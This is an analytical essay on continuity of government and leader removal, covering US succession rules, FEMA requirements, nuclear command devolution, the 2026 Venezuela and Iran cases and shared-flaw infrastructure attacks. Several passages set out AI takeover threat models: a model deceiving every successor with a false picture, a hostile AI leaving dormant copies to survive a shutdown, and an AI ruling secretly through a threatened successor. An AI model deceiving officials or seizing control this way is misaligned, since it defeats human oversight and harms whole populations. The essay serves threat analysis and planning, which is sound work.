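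A president may also be alive but unable to govern. Under the 25th Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can transfer the president's powers to the vice president. The people of Tenochtitlan did something similar in 1520, when they replaced Moctezuma while Cortés held him prisoner. The president can reclaim his powers by declaring in writing that he is fit. If the vice president and cabinet object within four days, Congress decides, and a two-thirds vote of both houses is needed to stop him from resuming his powers. But a captor could force a president to write the declaration, and the vice president and cabinet would then have to disbelieve it and object.

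The rules could also leave two people claiming the presidency. A cabinet member who takes over because the House has no Speaker may have to give way once it elects one, and legal scholars dispute whether members of Congress belong in the line of succession. After an attack, each claimant might have a respectable legal argument and some officials willing to obey.

Having a rule doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. When a gunman wounded Ronald Reagan in March 1981, White House lawyers had papers ready to transfer his powers, but nobody signed them. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he came next after the vice president, when two other officials were ahead of him.

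### Keeping each department working

A president's successor can do little if the departments below have stopped working. FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024), a directive from the US disaster agency, sets minimum standards for every federal agency. Each agency must identify the essential functions it cannot postpone, then work out which staff, equipment, records and buildings those functions need.

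| What an agency might lose | What it must have ready |
|---|---|
| Its head | At least three successors, listed by position, with one in another region where possible |
| Someone with legal power to act | Written delegations that state their limits and when they begin and end |
| Its main building | An alternate site that can take over within 12 hours and work for at least 30 days |
| Its headquarters staff | A devolution site outside the region, with staff chosen in advance and the same deadlines |
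| Its usual communications | Fallback methods in a set order, such as mobile phones, satellite phones and finally radio |

FEMA also encourages agencies to spread their everyday work over several regions, so that some staff don't have to move. This partly fixes a weakness of older plans, which relied on a warning early enough for people to relocate. The *Continuity Planning Framework for the Federal Executive Branch* (2024) describes a shift away from that reliance.

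The attacks of 11 September 2001 severely tested American plans for governing in a crisis. George W. Bush was in Florida and had trouble reaching officials from his plane. Vice President Dick Cheney, in a bunker beneath the White House, authorized fighters to shoot down hijacked aircraft. By then the last one had already crashed, and the officers who received the authorization did not pass it to the pilots circling Washington and New York. People outside the top leadership acted faster. Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ordered every aircraft in the country to land. Passengers on United Flight 93 learned from phone calls what had happened to the other planes and attacked their hijackers.

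### The review of continuity policy

Donald Trump ordered a review of these policies in March 2025. The White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) gave his national security adviser 180 days, until mid-September, to recommend changes to national continuity policy. The documents under review included a memorandum that Joe Biden had signed on 19 January 2025, the day before he left office. The White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025), which Biden signed the same day, revoked five of the eight sections of a 2020 order on the subject.

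The White House does not appear to have published the results of the continuity review, though it may have kept them secret. Trump had also asked for a national resilience strategy within 90 days. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) came out in June 2026, about a year late, and doesn't mention the review. It favours "distributed command, control, operations, and coordination" across the regions of the United States, and more responsibility for states and towns.

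Trump also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to propose changes to the federal lists of essential functions, which his order calls overlapping and too broad. FEMA's 2024 directive depends on those lists, so its requirements may change.

The strategy is of little use in preparing for an AI takeover. It treats AI as a technology to build and adopt, and it directs planners toward realistic risks instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Whether this guidance excludes a loss of control over AI depends on which officials compile the new national risk register.

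### What the Aztecs and Incas already had

The Aztecs and Incas also had ways to replace a ruler. In Tenochtitlan, a council of nobles chose each ruler from the royal family. It chose Cuitláhuac in 1520 and, after smallpox killed him, Cuauhtémoc, who led the city until the Spaniards captured him in August 1521. An Inca emperor could name an heir from among his sons, but no fixed order determined who came next if the heir died too. This allowed the civil war between Atahualpa and Huascar. A fixed order would have helped if both brothers' supporters had accepted it.

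Better communications are a smaller advantage of modern plans than one might expect, because a good network helps whoever controls the centre. Atahualpa's relay runners worked every day, so the system was well tested, but their speed helped Pizarro as soon as he held the emperor.

The Incas seem to have had no rule that generals should ignore orders from a captured emperor. Chalcuchima had a large army but did not try to free Atahualpa, and he eventually went to Cajamarca himself. Prison services in the United States commonly train staff that a hostage has no authority, whatever their rank. With a similar rule, and a general already appointed to take command, the Incas might have attacked Cajamarca in the first weeks. They might also have decided not to risk Atahualpa's life.

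Modern armies and governments can also authenticate orders, usually with codes that only the proper sender should have. Authentication would have caught a Spaniard who sent orders in Atahualpa's name without his consent, but it would not have helped against Pizarro, because Atahualpa gave the orders himself.

FEMA has agencies list successors by position so that the list stays valid when people change jobs. This creates a weakness because it teaches staff to obey whoever holds the position. Pizarro relied on the same kind of obedience when he installed Inca emperors he had chosen.

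### Who may fire when nobody answers

Nuclear forces are the extreme case of devolved command, in which planners authorize lower commanders in advance to act if orders from above stop. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called the difficulty the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), because leaders want nuclear weapons always to fire when ordered and never otherwise. Locks, codes and a single person in charge make unauthorized use less likely, but an enemy can then prevent retaliation by killing that person or cutting the lines to the weapons.

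Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that American command posts and communications were much easier to destroy than the missiles they controlled. This put pressure on leaders to launch as soon as they received warning of an attack, before they could be sure the warning was true. Paul Bracken argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that the president's role was as much to prevent the use of nuclear weapons as to order it. In a crisis, many commanders would have weapons ready, and an enemy who understood that the president might be the one person who could restrain them would have good reason not to kill the president.

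In the late 1950s Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and they couldn't reach the president. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a commander who faced a large Soviet military action and got no answer from Washington could start a nuclear war on his own. Lyndon Johnson renewed the instructions in 1964 and narrowed them in 1968. Whether anyone holds such authority today is secret.

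Coded locks, by contrast, centralized control of nuclear weapons. Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, and the Air Force later fitted its Minuteman missiles with a similar device. Blair said that his commanders had set the Minuteman code to eight zeros so that it would never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

Britain leaves written orders with its missile submarine crews, who are likely to survive an attack that destroys the government. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters, one for each submarine, and each crew locks its letter in a safe. A captain opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The captain's checks reportedly include listening for BBC Radio 4. Former officials say that a prime minister can tell the captain to retaliate, to hold fire, to use his own judgment or to join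 an allied navy. The crew can fire without a code from London. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Soviet officers and engineers described it after the Cold War, and their accounts differ in detail. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether it could still contact the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not make contact, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Perimeter, thought it made war less likely because leaders who trusted it would not have to launch on an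 uncertain warning. But the Soviet Union kept it secret, so it could not discourage an American attack.

A simple calculation shows why leaders might grant such authority only in a crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would have an 80 percent chance of destroying each command post, and that each post has a 0.1 percent chance of ordering an unauthorized launch in a given period.

| Posts that can order a launch | Chance that an attack destroys all of them | Chance of an unauthorized launch |
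|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 2.0% |

If the chance of an attack in that period is 1 percent, the chance that an attack comes and a single post fails to retaliate is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8 percent. Adding the 0.1 percent chance of an unauthorized launch gives about 0.9 percent. The total is 0.8 percent for five posts and 2.0 percent for twenty, so wide delegation is the worst choice. If the chance of an attack rises to 50 percent, the total is about 40 percent for one post and under 3 percent for twenty. This calculation treats both failures as equally bad, although many people would think an unauthorized launch much worse, and it ignores any effect of delegation on the enemy's decision to attack.

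Officers are also more likely to misjudge events in a crisis. In October 1962, American ships near Cuba dropped small explosive charges to signal the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signals, but the crew seems not to have received it. According to one officer aboard, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo readied before others calmed him. Other Soviet officers doubted that he came so close to firing.

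Requiring two officers to agree lowers the risk from one reckless officer. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly deciding to fire, and they decide independently, the chance that both do so is one in a million. But their decisions aren't independent if both believe the same false message. Armies can delegate control of conventional weapons more freely, as Iran did in the 2026 war, because a local commander's mistake is less likely to end in catastrophe.

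### Forged, withheld and filtered messages

Most continuity planners had bombs, storms and epidemics in mind. Such events kill people and close buildings, but survivors usually know that something has happened, and the messages they receive are usually genuine. FEMA's directive also covers cyberattacks and compromised software, but its main remedies are another site, another channel or a backup copy, which help much less if the attacker is shaping what officials believe.

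German officers turned a continuity plan against its own government in July 1944. Hitler had approved Operation Valkyrie, under which the army at home would restore order in an emergency. Officers plotting to overthrow him rewrote the plan so that troops would seize the ministries and arrest SS leaders. After Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb went off at Hitler's headquarters on 20 July, the plotters issued the Valkyrie orders from Berlin and announced that Hitler was dead. Because the orders came through the usual channels, troops began to surround the ministries, and the army in Paris arrested more than a thousand SS men and police.

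The 1944 coup against Hitler collapsed within hours because he had survived and his headquarters could still telephone Berlin. Major Otto Ernst Remer was sealing off the government district with his battalion when Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, put him on the phone with Hitler. Remer recognized the voice and turned his men against the plotters. Software can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording, so a similar call today would be much weaker evidence that a leader was alive.

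An enemy who captures a communication channel can deceive its users for longer when nobody compares the messages with another source. From 1942, German counterintelligence officers in the occupied Netherlands made captured agents send radio messages to the British service that had trained them. One operator left out the security check meant to show he was free, but staff in London disregarded the omission. They went on parachuting agents into the Netherlands for more than a year, and the Germans captured about fifty.

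Codes make it much harder to forge an order, but they don't stop an attacker from blocking messages. A British submarine captain treats silence as evidence that his government is gone, and Perimeter's designers made silence one of the conditions for passing the decision to the bunker. An attacker who cut communications could therefore trigger this transfer of authority while the leaders were still alive. The British and Soviet designers both required further evidence for this reason, but that evidence has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control.

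ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* reports that, under American memoranda of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency will oversee cryptographic standards and key management for national security systems. Common standards make weak codes less likely, but a serious failure in that office could affect many agencies.

A week earlier Trump had directed the same agencies to adopt AI faster and to use the most advanced models. The systems must be steerable, controllable and safe from unauthorized interference, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026) adds that, without prior approval, no company or other body may disable or modify an AI system that the military depends on. This rule protects soldiers from a supplier who withdraws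 a system during a war, but it could also slow a supplier's response after it discovers that its model is deceiving people.

If one AI model sorted intelligence, drafted options and summarized replies for a US president, it would probably do the same for the next person in line. Replacing the president would then not end the model's influence, and all eighteen people in the line of succession might receive the same false picture. The model would not need to take a leader captive, because lawful officials would freely give authentic orders based on that picture. But officials also talk to one another, read the news and distrust their staff, so the model would have to deceive many people consistently. There is no public evidence that any AI system has this much influence over a government.

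An emergency without a visible attacker also makes it hard to know when to begin a continuity plan. On 13 November 2026 the FAA stopped departures across the United States for nearly five hours. IBTimes UK's *Mullin Heads to Congressional Hearing After Historic FAA Ground Stop* describes an overloaded network that disrupted aviation communications. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy did not know exactly what had overloaded it. Banks and Microsoft had trouble at about the same time. *Mullin says expert blamed AI for outages as Duffy calls situation ‘head-scratcher'* (Carter, 2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said an expert had blamed AI. Mullin also blamed 50-year-old aviation equipment and said there was no cyber threat. Old equipment may well be the whole explanation, but several days after a visible failure, senior officials could not agree on the cause.

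### Planning for a loss of control over AI

Researchers have begun to write plans for the period after an AI system escapes human control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, from cases in which an AI deliberately works against people. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and a planned series of increasingly strong measures for a hostile AI. In the strongest, governments would shut down power and production and accept catastrophic damage to prevent a permanent loss of control.

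Leaders may refuse to order a network shutdown if they expect their own state to collapse too. Gruetzemacher argues that they will be more willing to act if continuity-of-government plans assure them that institutions can keep working afterwards. He also expects such plans to deter an AI from attempting a takeover by making it less certain of success. This would depend on the AI believing that officials would use the plans.

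Existing continuity plans are poorly suited to such a shutdown. Most agencies would lose the internet, telephones and perhaps satellite links, which FEMA prefers for communication, and would have to govern by radio and paper. FEMA requires alternate sites to have backup power and enough supplies to work for at least 30 days, but a shutdown might last longer. FEMA also assumes that the danger has passed by the last phase, a return to normal or to a "new normal". Gruetzemacher warns that an AI might leave dormant copies on many devices and return when people reconnect the networks. Officials would have to keep governing without the networks until they were confident that no copies remained.

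His framework doesn't cover how people would detect that an AI has escaped control and verify it. He thinks the response should still work if detection and verification are poor, and that catastrophic incidents may be easier to notice. This is less convincing if the hostile AI advises the officials who must authorize the response. They would need to know that the emergency was real, and technicians would need to know that the order to cut the power was genuine. A forged shutdown order could cause much of the damage that the plan is meant to prevent.

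Gruetzemacher cites work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at the RAND Corporation, on security that depends on physical and mathematical limits no intelligence can get around. Such security could force even a very capable AI to use riskier methods, including persuading people. With better codes, the successors themselves would then be the easier target. States could give some of them staff and sources of information that don't depend on the AI used at headquarters, and require a meeting in person before the most drastic orders take effect. The meeting would take hours, and in a fast attack officials would face the same pressure to act on an unconfirmed message that Blair found in the nuclear command system.

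## Venezuela and Iran in 2026: two leaders removed, two outcomes

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. On 28 February American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader of Iran. Both states had rules of succession and kept governing. This continuity helped the attacker in Venezuela, where the new president cooperated closely with Washington, but it helped the defenders in Iran, where the new leaders went on fighting.

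### Venezuela under Maduro's deputy

The attack on Caracas began at 1:50 a.m., according to Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026). *Aftermath of US intervention*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), reports that at least 47 members of Venezuela's security forces and 32 Cuban soldiers were killed. The Americans flew Maduro and his wife to New York to face drug-trafficking and weapons charges. Trump said his administration would govern Venezuela until a safe transition was possible and would control the sale of its oil.

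Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, went on state television that day and said Maduro was still the only president. Her brother, who heads the National Assembly, appeared with her, as did the interior and defence ministers. Late that night the top court ordered her to take over, and she took the oath on 5 January. The EUAA gives the date as 5 March, but this looks like a mistake, since the news articles it cites are from 5 January.

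Reuters' *Maduro is out but his top allies still hold power in Venezuela* (2026) described how Maduro had shared power with a small circle of senior officials, each with a patronage network. A former American official told Reuters that Washington would have to remove many people at different levels to change anything. The power structure stayed in place, as the official expected, but Rodríguez herself changed the government's policies within weeks.

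By April she had replaced 17 ministers, fired the entire military leadership and opened the country to American oil and mining investors. She had overseen the detention of at least three businessmen tied to Maduro. *Maduro is gone, and the purge has begun*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, describes her as running the country "under instructions from the Trump administration". People close to her government said the White House often approved the dismissals and sometimes urged them. The administration had threatened to attack again if the new leaders refused to cooperate, and several officials likened her rule to governing with a gun to her head. A White House spokeswoman called the relationship mutually beneficial.

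"Instructions" may be too strong a word for the dismissals, which also removed people who could have challenged Rodríguez. It is hard to tell from outside whether Washington ordered the purge or she wanted it anyway. Some of the people who kept or gained power were unlikely American choices. The United States had sanctioned her new defence minister and was offering a $25 million reward for the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, who still held his post in April. The evidence of American control is stronger in foreign and economic policy, where she reversed positions she had defended for years and let the alliance with Cuba fall apart.

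Rodríguez's legal position is weak. MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reported that her 180-day mandate was about to run out in early July, nine days after earthquakes that killed more than 2,500 people. She stayed in office. In October a senior State Department official said Washington wants Venezuela to renew its top court and then its electoral authority. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, which would open a six-month period for calling an election. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) found on 3 December that nobody had set a date.

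María Corina Machado, the opposition leader and winner of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, returned in October after ten months abroad. The government has opened talks with parts of the opposition but has so far excluded her, according to dnoticias.pt's *Delcy Rodríguez anuncia indultos em casos de violência política* (2026).

### Iran after Khamenei

Khamenei had gathered his Defence Council at his office in Tehran, although he had warned publicly that foreign agents had infiltrated his security forces. The strike also killed the chief of the armed forces' general staff, the defence minister and the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful force separate from the regular army. Within hours a three-man council took over the leader's powers, as the constitution requires.

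Two days later, Vatanka (2026) doubted in *After Khamenei* whether the Assembly of Experts, the 88 clerics who choose a supreme leader, could meet while the bombing continued. The clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba on 8 March.

Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that he did not even send a written message to the main funeral ceremonies for his father in July. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in August that communicating with him was very difficult, then said in September that they had met twice. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* concludes that he holds the formal authority while the Guards seem to have gained more room to shape decisions. Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) that a group of military, clerical and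 civilian figures had been making the decisions.

Iranian forces fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases around the Gulf from the first day, and soon closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. A ceasefire began on 8 April. On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. According to *Timeline* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, American forces struck Iran again on 26 June, Trump declared the ceasefire over on 8 July, and the 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal.

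On 9 November Trump called the war "militarily, effectively over". About two weeks later he said he was leaning toward another major campaign after the start of 2027, according to Israel National News' *Iran cannot remain in state of 'neither war nor peace'*. The American blockade of Iran's ports continues.

Iran has suffered heavily for holding out. Counts of its dead range from about 3,400 to more than 7,600. Annual inflation reached 89.8 percent in September, and the International Monetary Fund expects the economy to shrink by 7.6 percent in 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Will The Iranian Regime Survive?*.

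### The mosaic defence and its price

The Revolutionary Guards had prepared for an attack of this kind. In 2005 they announced a doctrine called mosaic defence, which hands command down to the provinces. USIP's *Iran's Military Doctrine*, by Michael Connell, describes 31 commands, one for Tehran city and one for each of the 30 provinces Iran then had. The Guards began creating the provincial commands in about 2007 or 2008, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence institute.

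Each command has its own intelligence, weapons and communications, and can call on the Basij, a volunteer militia. If headquarters stops answering, each commander acts on general instructions received in advance.

The Guards had studied American campaigns in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Balkans. The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026) explains that early strikes on highly centralized governments had often given the United States the advantage in those wars within weeks. Iran's planners therefore concluded that centralization makes a state easier to defeat, which is also roughly the popular explanation for the fall of the Aztecs and Incas.

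The doctrine did little for Iran in its first big test, in June 2025. Israel attacked and killed many senior commanders in the first 48 hours, and Iran's missile salvos became smaller and less coordinated over the twelve days of fighting. *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Carvalho and Rego 2026) argues that the deaths threw the command structure into chaos, and that Iran put the doctrine fully into effect only in 2026, when the American build-up gave it warning. Israel had also destroyed many launchers in 2025, which would have reduced the salvos under any command system. Still, the 31 commands had existed for well over a decade by then, so setting them up was evidently not enough. The local commanders probably also needed to know in advance what to do.

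A drawback of delegating command became visible on the second day of the 2026 war, when Iranian weapons hit Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) reports that foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said the attack "was not our choice" and that the units were isolated and following general instructions. Araghchi had a motive for blaming local commanders, because he could hardly defend an attack on a mediator. A few days later Pezeshkian apologized to the Gulf states and promised to restrain further strikes. Hardliners and figures close to the Guards criticized him, and he partly backed down.

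Modern Diplomacy's opinion article *No One Behind the Wheel* warns that nobody may be able to recall a force that fights on authority granted in advance. The ceasefire suggests that somebody could, because Iran did not attack Israel again until 7 June, two months after the truce began, according to Goel's chronology, *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'*.

Attacks on ships continued, either because they were harder to stop or because Tehran did not want to stop them. On 25 June, a week after the two governments signed the memorandum, a drone hit a commercial vessel in the strait. The United States blamed Iran and bombed it the next day. No public evidence shows whether Tehran ordered the attack or a local commander decided on it.

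A truce is harder to keep with many commanders. Suppose each of 31 commands independently has a 2 percent chance (an invented figure) in any week of launching an attack that its government doesn't want. The chance that all of them hold their fire for a week is 0.98³¹, or about 53 percent. Over the roughly 11 weeks that the truce had lasted by 25 June, that chance falls to about one in a thousand. A single command with the same weekly risk would get through the 11 weeks about 80 percent of the time. Even well-disciplined commanders would find it hard to keep such a truce, because the enemy can't easily tell an unauthorized attack from a deliberate one.

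### Other explanations for Iran's survival

Mosaic defence is only one possible reason why Iran held out. Yeganeh (2026), in *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime*, points to Iran's institutions, since the Guards, the regular army, the security agencies and the civil administration could all replace their dead and carry on. He draws on *Bombing to Win* (1996), in which the political scientist Robert Pape argued that even highly centralized governments can't direct a modern war in detail from the top. Stalin, for example, sent representatives to the front with authority to take command. On this view, most large armies are less centralized than their governments, and mosaic defence took a common practice further.

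In *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, Shuker and Milburn (2026) give more weight to the Strait of Hormuz. They acknowledge the decentralized command but think Iran planned to survive long enough to make the war too expensive for its enemies. The price of Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, rose from about $72 a barrel just before the war to a peak of $126 on 30 April.

The attackers also did not send an army to occupy the country. Terrain may be part of the reason, since mountains line much of Iran's border and most of its big cities lie far inland. No rival inside Iran took power when Khamenei died, because the opposition was divided and the government kept control of nearly all the country's organized armed forces.

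Each explanation fits a different part of the war. Oil prices can help explain why Trump wanted a ceasefire in April, but they can't explain why missile units kept firing on the first day. Mountains would have slowed an invasion, but they don't stop aircraft. Carvalho and Rego note that mosaic defence was mainly a plan for resisting a land invasion, with local units fighting behind the enemy's lines, so the 2026 war has tested only part of it.

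Comparing Iran with Venezuela also weakens two of these explanations. The United States did not occupy Venezuela either, yet Venezuela's government gave way. Its institutions also survived the loss of the leader and then carried out policies that suited Washington. Working institutions can explain why a state doesn't collapse, but not whose orders it follows afterwards.

### Whether control passed to the attacker

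Pizarro's capture of Atahualpa suggested three conditions under which an attacker who seizes a centre gains control. The table applies them to Venezuela and Iran.

| Condition | Venezuela | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| People obey the office, whoever holds it | Mostly. Ministers, judges and generals accepted Rodríguez, partly for fear of another attack. | Yes. Officials accepted an interim council and then a leader whom they rarely or never saw. |
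| No rival centre is ready to take over | Mostly. Rodríguez dismissed likely rivals and worked with Cabello. Machado had popular support but no troops. | No. The Assembly of Experts chose a successor outside the attackers' control. |
| The attacker can have orders issued in the accepted form | Yes, to the extent that Rodríguez complies. | No. Nobody in the government would issue orders for the attackers. |

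Iranians' obedience to the office helped the defenders because Iran's own clerics chose who held it. In Venezuela, the same habit helped the United States because the next person in line was willing to deal with the Americans. American officials had been considering Rodríguez as a successor since 2025 and had been in indirect contact with her, though there is no evidence that she knew of the raid beforehand. Trump seems to have hoped for something similar in Iran. He said in June that the war had removed two sets of leaders and that the third was "very rational", but fighting resumed within weeks.

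Capturing Maduro alive probably mattered less than having Rodríguez, his deputy, next in line. Pizarro ruled through Atahualpa, but the Americans jailed Maduro in New York and dealt with Rodríguez, which is closer to what Pizarro did with the emperors he installed later. Unlike those emperors, Rodríguez lives in her own capital among her own guards, and the United States keeps her cooperation by threatening another attack and offering relief from sanctions.

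To take over a state this way, an AI would need a successor it could threaten or persuade. If it could only kill or discredit the leader, it would face an alarmed government and a successor it had not chosen.

### Larger studies of leader removal

Venezuela and Iran differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause. Iran has about three times as many people, could close a vital shipping route, and had spent two decades preparing for an American attack. Venezuela is much closer to the United States, and its governing party was already divided. The outcomes are less than a year old. Rodríguez could fall or stop cooperating, and a ruined economy could still bring down Iran's government. Researchers have looked for patterns in larger samples.

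In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken collected data on nearly 300 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. They compared the successful attempts with the failed ones, because luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. Hitler, for example, left a Munich beer hall in 1939 thirteen minutes before a bomb went off. Comparing countries with and without assassinations would be misleading, since countries in turmoil have more assassinations.

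They found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an assassin killed an autocrat than after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions. The effects on war were less clear. Assassinations seemed to intensify small conflicts, and there was weaker evidence that they helped end large ones.

This lends some support to the view that a country depends more on its leader when power is concentrated in one person. But most autocracies did not become democracies after an assassination, and the study did not measure whether the assassin's side gained control. Many of the assassins acted alone or in small groups, without an army.

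Studies of armed groups disagree more sharply. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) examined 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which a group lost a leader, counting a group as collapsed if it was inactive for the next two years. Of the groups that lost leaders, 53 percent collapsed, compared with 70 percent of those that did not. Large, old and religious groups were especially unlikely to collapse after losing a leader.

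Bryan Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), studied 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and found nearly the opposite, that groups were more likely to end if they lost a leader. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that kept its leader. The effect was roughly half as large for groups that were ten years old, and it disappeared at about twenty.

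Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) uses an approach like Jones and Olken's to compare successful and failed attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders, covering 118 attempts in 90 campaigns. After a successful attempt, the campaign was more likely to end soon and to end in a government victory, and the insurgents made fewer attacks.

The studies disagree partly because their methods differ. Governments put most effort into finding the leaders of dangerous and durable groups, while weak groups often collapse before anyone captures their leaders. In Jordan's comparison, this makes decapitation look less effective than it is. Her two-year limit also leaves out groups that declined slowly, while Price followed each group until it ended. Johnston's design avoids much of the first problem, but his sample is small and includes only insurgencies.

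Jordan and Price agree that young groups are more vulnerable than old ones to the loss of a leader. In 2026 the Islamic Republic was 47 years old, large and religious, so on either account Khamenei's death was unlikely to destroy it. It may be more durable still because, as a state, it has taxes, courts and an army.

These studies measure whether an organization ends or changes, but Pizarro wanted the Inca state to keep running and serve him. *Catastrophic Success* (2021), by the political scientist Alexander Downes, comes closer to his situation. It examines about 120 cases between 1816 and 2008 in which foreign powers removed a country's leader. Downes finds that these removals made civil war more likely and did not reliably improve relations between the two countries. One reason is that a leader who depends on a foreign power has to satisfy both that power and people at home, who usually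 want different things.

Manco was in that position before he turned on Pizarro, and Rodríguez is in it now, between Washington and a ruling party that spent decades denouncing American power. In Energy Connects' *Venezuela’s Rodríguez Consolidates Power After Maduro Ouster* (2026), David Smilde, a Venezuela expert at Tulane University, described her as "walking a tightrope". An AI that ruled through a human leader would face the same difficulty if people knew about the arrangement. If it stayed secret, the leader would have less to fear from them, and the AI could keep its hold for longer.

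## Many sites with one flaw: shared software and shared AI models

The 31 commands of Iran's Revolutionary Guards can withstand the loss of headquarters only if they don't all fail together. If all 31 relied on the same make of radio, an enemy who found a flaw in it could cut off their communications at once. That would be a common-mode failure, in which separate units fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. Infrastructure can therefore be spread across a country and still be centralized if its parts all depend on one product.

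### The odds when units share a flaw

In the earlier probability model, an attacker with even odds of taking any one unit had about a 0.1 percent chance of taking ten independent units. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that all ten share a flaw that lets the attacker take them all. The attacker's chance of taking all ten becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 20 percent, which is roughly two hundred times higher than before.

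| Chance that one flaw opens every unit | Attacker takes both of 2 units | Attacker takes all of 10 | Attacker takes all of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 26% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 29% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

Adding units soon stops helping the defender, because the attacker's chance of success can't fall below the chance of a shared flaw. The flaw matters less to an attacker who needs only six of the ten units, because that attacker already has a 38 percent chance without it and a 50 percent chance with it.

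Organizations still have good reasons to share components, because a large supplier can usually afford better security than ten small sites can. Suppose a shared product cuts an attacker's chance of taking each of ten sites from 50 percent to 10 percent, but has a 20 percent chance of containing a flaw that opens all ten. On average, the attacker would take 2.8 sites instead of 5. An owner who considers only their own site should buy the shared product, because it lowers that site's risk from 50 percent to 28 percent. But if all ten owners buy it, the chance of losing every site rises from 0.1 percent to 20 percent.

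### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, intruders attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, a national team that handles computer security incidents, describes the attacks and compares them to arson, because the intruders demanded no ransom and only tried to destroy.

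The farms were small sites spread over the country. Each one sends its electricity through a substation that normally has no staff and that a distribution company monitors and controls remotely. But every site the intruders entered had the same make of security device between its network and the internet, and every device accepted a password without a second check. Much of the equipment behind these devices still had the manufacturer's passwords. CERT Polska learned that firms in the industry commonly reuse accounts at several sites, so one stolen password could have given access to many farms. The intruders could not get into some workstations that had a different password, and those survived.

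If the intruders had a 50% chance of getting into each farm, independent of the others, they would have entered all 30 about once in a billion attempts. This calculation exaggerates how unlikely the result was, because CERT Polska counted only the farms the intruders entered, not any where they may have failed. Still, so many break-ins on one day would be hard to explain if the farms had nothing in common.

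The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, which a US government alert quoted by CyberScoop called a loss of both "view and control". The intruders had wrecked the equipment that relayed data and commands, but the turbines and solar panels could run without it, so the farms kept producing electricity. CERT Polska thought the intruders had enough access to put production at risk too. Even if they had stopped all 30 farms, the Polish grid would have remained stable, because the farms supplied too little of its power. A shared flaw would be much more dangerous in a country's main power stations.

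At the large heat plant, the intruders had gained accounts with broad privileges and stolen information about its operations. They then tried to wipe its computers. The antivirus software did not recognize the wiping program, but another security product detected its behaviour and stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started. The plant's customers did not lose heat. Companies buy such products because one shared component can protect a whole network at once, as it did here.

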